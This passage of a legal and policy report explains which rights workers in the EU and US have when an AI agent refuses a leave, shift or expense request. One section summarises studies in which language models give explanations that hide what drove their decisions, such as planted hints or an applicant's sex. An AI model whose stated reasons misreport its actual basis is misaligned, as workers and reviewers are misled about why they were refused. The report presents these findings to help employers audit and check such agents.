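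The decision must still have legal or similarly significant effects, and the worker must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must also be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers systems meant for decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that only processes leave or expenses.

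Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR will usually provide it for solely automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most where a person was involved in the decision.

Article 86's starting date is unclear. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* don't mention Article 86 or its chapter. But the rules that classify employment systems as high-risk were postponed to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A worker could argue that the right already exists because Annex III is part of the law. Her employer could answer that no system listed in Annex III counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The employer's argument seems somewhat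 stronger, so until December 2027 a worker would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

### Why an agent's stated reason may be false

Both laws assume that the employer knows why the request failed. If the employer asks its agent for the reason, it will get a fluent answer, but a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not report what determined the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does.

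Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. They illustrate the first with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it tended to prefer the woman, and when the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes, it tended to prefer the other applicant. Its explanations cited skills and age but never mentioned sex. A rejected man who read one of them would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

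In a common test, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, for instance that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 75% of its own. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

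Young's most relevant result for workers, who normally see only a model's final answer, comes from a rougher keyword search. Mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be worse at admitting that it used a suspicious hint than at explaining how it used a roster. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to a personnel decision. Eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models each matched 100 invented clients with a financial adviser and named the three facts about the client that mattered most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time and checked whether the choice changed. In about 58% of responses, at least one fact the model had left out affected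 the choice more than a fact it had cited. On a second task, rating how risky a prompt was, this happened in about 26% of responses.

The cited facts were still informative, and other research is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a particular employee was likely to quit. Five other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different employee, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

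A model's reasons may also be less stable than its decisions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), researchers had GPT-5-mini choose between two options for a hospital, then made the options equal on one attribute at a time. Depending on the attribute, the model's choice changed in 9% to 24% of cases and its stated reason in 17% to 43%. But in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most models that gave opposite answers to the same question wrote very similar reasoning for both.

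An agent's stated reason is sometimes wrong about what is in the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to answer quiz questions and say what information was missing from an option they had rejected. About 32% of their specific complaints were about information the option already included. When Rastogi supplied a fact that was missing, one group of three models changed its choice more often than after an irrelevant sentence, but a second group showed no clear difference. Large commercial models should make fewer such mistakes, but if an agent tells a worker that she sent no medical form, she should still check whether the form is in her file.

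None of these experiments tested an agent that handles leave, and many of the models are no longer current. A clear written policy probably makes true reasons easier to give. Even so, an employer has little basis for treating the agent's own account as proof of why it refused the request.

### True reasons that don't help

Even a true explanation can leave a worker no better off if it gives only one of several reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing but owns a home and has savings above the limit. Either fact rules the family out. A model explained only that the savings were too high. If the family spent the savings and applied again, it would still be refused because it owns a home.

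Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, from software permissions to food assistance, and checked whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, explanations from the leading commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of cases, and those from small models in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the leading models averaged 84%. The test is generous because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, following their advice exactly as written led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

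An employer that checks only whether its explanations are accurate will miss this problem. When Arunkumar asked other models to judge whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly, but those ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation could help anyone. Asking models for every rule that caused the refusal worked much better, particularly with weaker models.

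### What an employer can rely on instead

The most reliable reason comes from the rule itself. If an ordinary program checks whether three clerks remain on duty, its result is the reason, and the agent only has to put it into words. Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules. When three small models received the complete list of reasons, their explanations passed the test 95% of the time on average. If a language model reads the policy and weighs the facts itself, it has no such result to report. An employer that wants to give true reasons should therefore use ordinary code to check fixed limits and headcounts.

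The employer also needs a copy of every record the agent retrieved and the exact version of the policy it used, which may differ from the employee handbook. These records are better for ruling out causes than for proving them. If the agent never opened the clerk's sickness record, that record can't have affected the refusal, but if the agent did open it, the log alone won't show whether it mattered.

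To find out, someone can run the request again with one fact changed. They could remove the sickness record, add one clerk to the roster, or change the clerk's reason for asking. If the outcome changes, the fact probably mattered, whatever the agent wrote. This also produces the kind of information the CJEU suggested giving to people like CK.

A single re-run proves little, because an agent may act differently when given the same case again. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, compared 2,957 runs of agents on invented compliance and data-repair cases, repeating each case three or eight times. Depending on the model and task, the agent reached the same decision every time in 64% to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so in 84% of the data-repair cases but took the same sequence of steps in only 26%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output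 of a model on a provider's servers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, because of rounding and the way the servers group requests.

The tester should therefore run the unchanged request several times first. If the agent refuses it ten times out of ten, but approves it ten times out of ten once the roster has an extra clerk, staffing was almost certainly decisive. If the agent refuses the unchanged request only seven times out of ten, the original refusal was partly luck, which is a good reason for a person to decide the request afresh.

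Everything else has to stay as it was when the decision was made, including the roster, the policy and the model, because a re-run on today's roster would test a different decision. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that reuses the stored responses from the original run and calls the model again only where someone has changed the input.

An employer can also keep irrelevant facts away from the agent. Luo and colleagues removed every fact that a model's explanation had not cited, then asked the model to decide again. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between how much each fact affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The method changes the decision to match the explanation, which could be harmful if the explanation left out something relevant, such as an exception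 for carers. It is simpler to withhold facts that should never count, such as a worker's sex, from the start.

Better models may eventually explain their decisions more reliably, but employers should be careful with vendors' claims that explanations are "faithful". According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training that improves one measure of faithfulness may not improve others.

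### The clerk's refusal

Suppose the clerk works from 9:00 to 17:00. On 30 November, she asks to work from 7:00 to 15:00 between 11 January and 9 April. Company policy requires three clerks until 17:00, and on Tuesdays and Thursdays the roster has exactly three, including her. There is no record of a colleague agreeing to cover for her.

A poor notice might read:

> After careful consideration, we are unable to approve your request because of operational needs.

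She can't tell from this whether the problem is the dates, the number of hours or a mistake in the roster. A more detailed notice could be worse if the agent wrote that the first quarter is unusually busy without having looked at any workload figures, because she might then spend her appeal arguing about the wrong thing.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, gives a useful comparison. Telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't show her what to check. Telling her that it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve lets her dispute the record or the way the employer applied the requirement. A good notice to the clerk would be similarly specific:

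> We have refused your request to work from 7:00 to 15:00 between 11 January and 9 April. Rule 4.2 of the flexible hours policy (version 6) requires three clerks until 17:00, and your change would leave only two on Tuesdays and Thursdays. There would be enough on other days. No other rule prevented approval. We could approve the request if another clerk covered Tuesday and Thursday afternoons, or if you changed your hours only on the other three days. An AI agent made this decision, and no person checked it first. It used your request, your contract and the roster as of 10:14 on 30 November. It did not ask your supervisor about cover. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, you can reply by 14 December. The office manager, who can change the decision, will read your reply and answer within five working days.

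The clerk now knows that she should mention her colleague's offer. She also has a partial solution that the poor notice would have hidden.

The office manager needs more detail than the clerk. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical decisions with the people responsible for them. That definition covers a model from training to use, but the same principle works for a single refusal. The software should record each step as it happens, because an account the agent writes afterwards could have all the faults described above.

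| Part of the record | Entry in the clerk's case | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Her original message and the dates and hours the agent took from it | Whether the agent misread her |
| Policy | Full text of version 6, including linked files, and which of them the agent could open | Whether the agent missed an exception or used a different text from the handbook |
| Records retrieved | Contract and roster, with the values and the time of retrieval | Whether the data were wrong or out of date |
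| Failed or missing searches | No search for cover agreements | What the agent couldn't have known |
| Rule results | Staffing rule failed on Tuesdays and Thursdays; notice period and length of service passed | Whether the notice gave every reason |
| Steps | Each search or action in order, with its inputs, results, errors and retries | Where the process went wrong |
| System | Versions of the model, its instructions and the connected software | Whether a re-run uses the same setup |
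| Human involvement | None before the refusal | Who was responsible, and what that person looked at |
| Notice | Exact text and time of sending | Whether the stated reason matches the rule results |

When the clerk replies that a colleague will cover for her, the manager can see that the agent applied the rule correctly to an incomplete roster. He confirms the arrangement, updates the roster and approves the request without needing to ask the agent why it refused. If the clerk suspected that her caring duties had counted against her, he would need to re-run the request with a different reason in it to check.

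The full record contains information about her colleagues, so the copy she receives may have to leave out their names. The employer should keep the original until her time to complain or sue has run out. It should also do any re-runs soon after she complains, because the vendor may retire the model that refused her request.

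## What do the EU's platform work directive and AI Act add?

Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once a person has taken a real part in refusing a worker's request. Two newer EU laws can apply even when software only supports a person's decision. The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives people who work through apps a procedure for challenging such decisions. The AI Act covers employers in general, but it mostly regulates how companies build and supervise AI systems and gives individual workers much less.

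### Who the directive covers

The directive applies to "digital labour platforms" such as Uber and Glovo. To count as one, a company must provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly through an app or website, organise individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. The four employees' company uses such a system, but its agent handles personnel requests, not customers' orders, so none of the four can use the directive.

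The platform work directive's rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed couriers as well as employed ones. But its rights to an explanation and a review don't apply to "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. A driver who is genuinely in business for himself and sells rides to consumers through an app may fall into this group. The 2019 regulation has its own complaint rules.

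### The procedure, from notice to correction

Suppose a courier asks to trade a Saturday shift with a colleague, and her platform's app refuses because the colleague's scooter licence seems to have expired. Her country has put the directive into national law.

By her first working day, and without her asking, the platform had to tell her in writing that it uses automated systems, what kinds of decisions they make or support, which data and main parameters they use, and how much weight each parameter has. It must also inform her before any change that affects her working conditions.

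Under Article 10(5), "a human being" must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's contract or account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. Mistakes in such decisions seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

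The directive doesn't define how much the human has to do, so a platform could still employ someone just to click "confirm". But staff who oversee the systems must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A court that followed the Amsterdam appeal judges would probably expect the person who closes an account to have the same competence, training and authority.

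The app may refuse a shift swap without a human's involvement, because the refusal doesn't close the courier's account. The courier can then ask for a spoken or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system made or supported. The directive defines these systems as ones used for decisions that "significantly affect" people, but its examples include decisions on working time, earnings and access to assignments, which makes the threshold easier to meet than the GDPR's. The preamble also mentions explaining "the lack of a decision", which would help someone whose request went unanswered.

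The platform must give her a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts and the reasons. This may be the most useful step in her case, because she can tell that person that her colleague has renewed his licence.

The platform must give written reasons for more serious decisions, without being asked and no later than the day the decision takes effect. These decisions include restricting, suspending or closing an account, refusing payment for work done, changing someone's contractual status, and any other decision that affects the essential aspects of the contract.

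If the explanation doesn't satisfy her, the courier can request a review. The platform then has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated".

It is debatable whether a refused swap qualifies for this review. Article 11(2) grants a review of "the decisions referred to in paragraph 1", which begins with any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported. A refused swap qualifies on that wording. But the preamble also mentions review of "significant decisions", as did the Commission on the day of the deadline, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If a court limited review to the decisions that require written reasons, refused swaps and the allocation of individual deliveries would get only an explanation and a conversation. The broader reading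 seems better, because the preamble offers a review to anyone dissatisfied with "the explanation or the reasons", and smaller decisions come with only an explanation.

Article 11 of the platform work directive is titled "Human review", but its second paragraph does not explicitly require a person to carry out the review. A platform might try to have a second AI agent write the reply. The title and preamble both suggest that this would not be allowed, but national laws could usefully clarify the rule.

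If the decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, not of her complaint, or pay compensation if it can't. If she complains on day 10, the platform's reply is due by day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

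The procedure's main weakness is that the platform has to correct only decisions that infringe a right. A courier with no right to swap shifts may receive a well-reasoned letter that still confirms the refusal. The outdated licence gives her a better argument, since the preamble counts data protection among the relevant rights and the GDPR requires accurate data, although the inaccurate data here are about her colleague.

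The platform work directive has stronger enforcement than most workplace rules. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum for breaches of the algorithmic management rules that concern personal data. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. If a worker loses her contract after using her rights under the directive and presents facts that suggest retaliation, the platform must usually prove that it had another reason.

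### Four countries met the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on reporting by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. EUobserver's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some of the other governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

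The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, not including Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, had asked the government for a bill.

A courier in Milan can therefore use the procedure now, but one in Berlin can't simply enforce it against a private platform, because a directive creates obligations for private companies only through national law. The Berlin courier can still ask a court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as possible. The EU's top court can fine governments that implement directives late, and in 2025 it fined Germany 34 million euros over a whistleblower directive, but workers don't receive that money.

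### When a personnel agent is high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, and point 4 covers work. Besides recruitment, it includes AI systems intended to make decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships", decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour.

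An agent built on a language model is an AI system under the AI Act. Software that only executes rules written by people isn't, which probably excludes a scheduling program like NICE's.

The next question is whether the agent's decisions affect the "terms" of employment. Three months of different hours and six weeks of medical leave followed by seated work surely do. The shift swap and the dinner are doubtful, because the agent arguably applies the existing terms without changing them. According to its preamble, the Act covers these systems because they may appreciably affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights, which also suggests that small requests are not covered.

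However, the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, not request by request. If one agent handles all four requests, the clerk's and technician's requests are enough to make it high-risk, so the safeguards also cover the warehouse worker. An employer could avoid this by giving swaps and expenses to a separate agent.

The vendor's instructions and marketing determine a system's intended purpose, so a vendor may want to describe its product as an assistant that makes no decisions. If an employer sets up that assistant to decide leave requests, Article 25 of the AI Act can make the employer the system's "provider", with the far heavier duties of the company that built it.

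### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify, for example, by performing only a "narrow procedural task" or by doing preparatory work for a person's assessment. The preamble's examples of narrow tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicates. An agent that reads the technician's form, extracts the dates and forwards it to the leave team would probably qualify.

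It is less clear whether the exemption covers a routine approver, an agent that compares a request with a written rule and grants or refuses it. A vendor would argue that comparing 60 euros with a meal limit is a narrow procedural task, and that meeting this one condition should be enough because the article lists its conditions as alternatives. But the preamble's examples are all clerical steps that come before a decision, and an agent that refuses a request does more than influence the outcome, because it determines it. The argument against exemption seems stronger, at least for requests like the clerk's, where a refusal can do real harm.

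The exemption is easier to justify for an agent that approves requests alone but sends possible refusals to a person, because its approvals don't harm the workers who asked for them. If the reviewer receives only the file, the agent has done little more than sort documents. If the reviewer also receives a recommendation to reject, the recommendation probably influences the decision, and the exemption becomes doubtful.

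A listed system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption. An agent is profiling if it considers how often the clerk has been ill or estimates how likely the salesman is to inflate his claims, but not if it only checks how many clerks are on duty until five o'clock. Profiling is hard to rule out with a language model, because the employer may not know how the model used the records it opened. The exemption is therefore easier to defend if the agent has no access to sickness records.

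A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and show it to the authorities on request.

### Human oversight and the employer's duties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

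Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of employers that use high-risk systems. They must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and ensure that the data they enter are relevant to the system's purpose. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Before using it at work, they must tell the affected workers and their representatives. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

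Article 14 requires human oversight that depends on the risk and on how independently the system operates, but it doesn't require a person to check each refusal. For leave requests, a vendor might therefore propose one trained administrator who watches a dashboard and can reverse any decision, but who may never look at the technician's file. Article 26 doesn't give the technician a right to have anyone look at it either. He may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86, and he can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but neither is an appeal.

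These duties also don't apply until 2 December 2027, the postponed date for high-risk employment systems. A high-risk system already on the market or in use before then falls under the Act only once its design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's model could well count as such a change, and vendors replace models often, so few agents are likely to stay exempt for long.

### The four requests under both laws

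The table compares the company's four employees with couriers who make similar requests in a country that has implemented the directive. It covers the case where the AI Act's duties have started and no exemption applies.

| Request | Courier, under the directive | Employee, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Shift swap | Explanation, contact person and probably a review within two weeks | Probably no rights, unless the same agent also handles listed decisions |
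| 60-euro expense | The same; written reasons if the refusal counts as withholding pay or affects an essential part of the contract | Probably no rights, unless the agent also evaluates his behaviour |
| Changed hours | The same, and probably written reasons, because hours are usually an essential part of the contract | Notice that AI is involved and trained oversight; an explanation if the effect is significant |
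| Medical leave with an accommodation | Written reasons and review; a person must decide if refusal would be as harmful as a suspension | Notice, trained oversight and almost certainly an explanation |

The largest gap is in the first row. The warehouse worker and the courier both lost a free Saturday because of a colleague's outdated file. The courier can talk to someone with the authority to explain the decision, and can probably insist on a written answer within two weeks. The warehouse worker depends on her supervisor being willing to help.

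The directive had a reason to treat platform workers differently. Its preamble notes that they "might not have direct contact with a human manager or supervisor", whereas most employees can complain to one in person. That reason weakens once an employer makes an AI agent the only route for requests. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, similarly argues that workers need an explanation and a review when software shapes an important decision they can't see into, whether or not a platform is involved. Citing the labour lawyer David Cabrelli, the article also accepts that ordinary workplaces may justify different thresholds or remedies, for instance where they already have an appeal procedure.

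The right to a review may not help the courier if she is self-employed, because she usually has no right to paid leave or shorter hours for the review to enforce. The technician may well have a statutory right to his leave, but EU law gives him no comparable two-week procedure for enforcing it when an agent makes a mistake.

### Parliament's call for rules covering all workers

In June 2025, a draft report for the European Parliament's employment committee recommended a directive on algorithmic management for workplaces in general, according to Inside Privacy's *Algorithmic Management*. The draft report followed a Commission study which found that existing EU law left some risks to workers unaddressed.

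Parliament adopted the resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The centre-right European People's Party had first secured an amendment removing the word "legislative", so Parliament asked the Commission only for a "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'*. The Commission was already divided over whether to include such rules in its planned Quality Jobs Act, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought the ambiguous wording was unlikely to end that deadlock. The Commission gave Parliament a non-committal response and was still assessing how far EU law already covered Parliament's points, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work European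 Commission keeps its intentions vague*.

The idea may still become part of the Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026, algorithmic management was one of five areas under consideration for the act, though the Commission might not propose new measures in all of them, according to a briefing by Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). By the end of November, its inclusion looked more likely. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) write in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management. They want the act to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors.

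Even if the Commission does so, Parliament and the national governments must then negotiate its proposal. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in 2021, and five years later most countries had still not implemented it. On a similar timetable, the warehouse worker would get her review in the early 2030s.

### The ILO's platform work convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). Delegates ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance.

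Article 15 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (Convention No. 193, 2026) lets platform workers request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can request a review only when a decision withholds money due to them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their work with the platform. A courier whose shift swap is refused might therefore get an explanation but not a review.

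The convention is weaker than the directive in other ways too. It covers decisions "generated by" an automated system, which may exclude decisions in which software only advised a person. It requires reviews "as appropriate" and "appropriate human involvement" without defining either, and it sets no deadline beyond avoiding "unreasonable delay". Even these provisions were heavily contested, according to Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*. One objection was that they regulate technology and so exceed the ILO's mandate.

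Like the directive, the convention covers only platforms, so it wouldn't help the four employees directly. It binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so June 2027 at the earliest. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, so neither is likely to be among the first to ratify.

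## What do Colorado and California require?

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so a worker's rights after an automated refusal depend mainly on her state. Colorado and California both have detailed rules that take effect in 2027. Colorado's rules can give an employee notice, a way to correct wrong data and a human review, but they exclude many routine decisions. California has privacy regulations on decisions made without human involvement, and a separate law on discipline and dismissal.

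### Which decisions Colorado covers

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, which required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care (Byte Back law blog, 2026). Before it took effect, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Small employers and non-profits must also comply (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, IAPP, 2026).

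Colorado's law covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The technology doesn't have to be AI, so a staffing program that only applies fixed rules, like the one from NICE, could count even though it probably falls outside the EU's AI Act. A chatbot that only answers questions about the leave policy doesn't count if it isn't intended for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

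The law protects "consumers", which it defines to include employees. It applies only to "consequential decisions", which relate to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for employment or one of six other areas, such as housing and insurance. Decisions about pay or other material terms also count if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to one of these areas.

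The law excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions, actions, and business processes", such as "routine scheduling" and workflow management, but only if they "do not materially influence" eligibility, selection, denial, compensation or access to an opportunity in a covered area. A roster decision that reduces someone's pay can therefore be consequential, even if it is routine for the employer. Without the condition on material influence, the exclusion could cover almost everything that an agent does with workers' requests.

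Routine scheduling is better read as an example of a category defined by the condition, so a scheduling decision that fails the condition isn't in the category. An employer could argue instead that the legislature named routine scheduling because it never has that kind of influence. But the condition can't be too easy to fail. Every refusal denies somebody something, so if a free Saturday were an "opportunity", the exclusion would cover almost nothing. A court would probably look for a real connection to pay, or to getting, keeping or advancing in a job.

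### The four requests in Colorado

The warehouse worker's swap is very probably excluded. She would work the same number of hours on a different day, so the refusal is a routine scheduling decision and doesn't affect her pay. If Sunday shifts paid a premium, she could argue that the refusal reduced her compensation.

Although the salesman has lost money, the law probably doesn't cover him, because repaying him for a dinner only returns what he spent, which is arguably not compensation for his work. The law also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, and a vendor might describe its expense checker that way. That description would fit poorly, since the program compares the dinner with a meal limit and nobody suspects him of inventing the dinner.

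The clerk would have to show that her hours are a material term of her job and that the refusal is reasonably likely to limit or effectively deny her access to the job. As under the GDPR, that depends on her family's circumstances. She has a fair argument if the refusal would force her to resign.

The technician has the strongest case, because he could lose his job without the leave and the seated work. His employer's best reply is that the law covers "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", and this decision creates no such relationship because he already has a job. That reading seems too narrow. The law lists employees separately from job applicants, and it covers decisions that terminate or revoke something, which can't happen to people who have never had the job. The regulators evidently had existing staff in mind too, since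 the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), used a software developer's refused promotion as an example.

### When a manager has seen the recommendation

Colorado's duties apply when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or "constraining". Clerical uses don't count. An agent that refuses the technician's leave request on its own clearly meets this definition. "Constraining" might also cover an agent that limits which types of leave a worker can select.

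The harder case is when a manager receives a recommendation and makes the final decision. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules for this case on 19 November 2026, as Staney (2026), who writes about recruiting, explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. The rules presume that the software influenced the decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision. If the clerk's manager saw the agent's recommendation before he refused her new hours, she doesn't have to prove that he relied on it.

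To rebut the presumption, the employer must show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, and had enough time, the authority to conduct the review and expertise in the subject. Evidence of a decision that went against the output also helps.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who sees each candidate's AI score but also studies work samples and interviews everyone. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager just hires the first name on a ranked list.

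This part of the rules changed during drafting. In August the attorney general's office was still asking the public to choose between two tests for influence, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the office to narrow the presumption (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber has a point, because the statute requires the output to affect the outcome, and a manager can look at a score without changing his mind. But the statute expressly lets the attorney general adopt presumptions, and the employer is far better placed than the worker to know what the manager did.

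Colorado's rules tell employers in advance what evidence of human involvement they need, whereas Uber found out in court. In the clerk's case, good evidence would show that her manager took the time to open the roster and ask her supervisor about cover. The supervisor would have told him about the colleague who had agreed to cover her afternoons, so the checks that rebut the presumption would probably also have prevented the mistake. But if the employer rebuts the presumption, the clerk gets no notice or review under this law.

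### From the refusal to the review

A covered decision gives the worker rights only if it has an "adverse outcome". This mainly means that the decision denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or the pay for it. It also includes materially worse terms than similar people receive, if those terms are likely to restrict access in a comparable way. Approvals normally have no adverse outcome, so an employer doesn't have to send individual notices about requests that its agent approves alone. It must still announce beforehand that it uses the software, but a prominent public notice is enough.

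Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the employer must send the worker a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The notice must explain how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. It must also explain the worker's rights to correct data and to have a person review the decision.

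The statute doesn't expressly require employers to give the reasons for the outcome. The August draft required the principal reasons, and a reference to the employer's "internal standards or policies" was not enough. A notice that says "Not approved: does not meet policy" fails that standard. Detailed notices like the one to the clerk in the earlier example easily meet it, and an employer that sends them runs little risk under either the statute or the draft.

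The worker can ask how to obtain her personal data and correct factual errors in it, but she has no right to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The technician, for example, could correct the date his form arrived, but not a prediction that he will soon be absent again.

The definition of "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer who is trained for the task and has the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it used and the main factors behind its output. For the technician, the primary evidence would be the form and the hospital discharge letter, not the agent's summary of them.

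Staney reports that under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft already barred automated tools. The ban prevents an employer from having a second agent check the first and calling the result human review. It could also cause a problem for careful employers, because a reviewer who re-runs a request with one fact changed, to find out why the agent refused it, is arguably using AI to assist him. It is probably safer to keep such tests separate from the review and let the reviewer work from the original records.

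The employer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that doesn't apply to the notice or to correction. A company that refuses thousands of small requests a month could argue that it can't afford to have someone look at each one again. That argument is much weaker for medical leave, where someone can lose their job because of a mistake. Since the law already excludes most low-stakes decisions, an employer should find it hard to argue that reviewing the rest is unreasonable.

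The adopted rules also give an employer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm that it has received a request for human review, and 45 days to complete the review. The August draft gave employers 10 business days to answer requests for more information sent by email or post.

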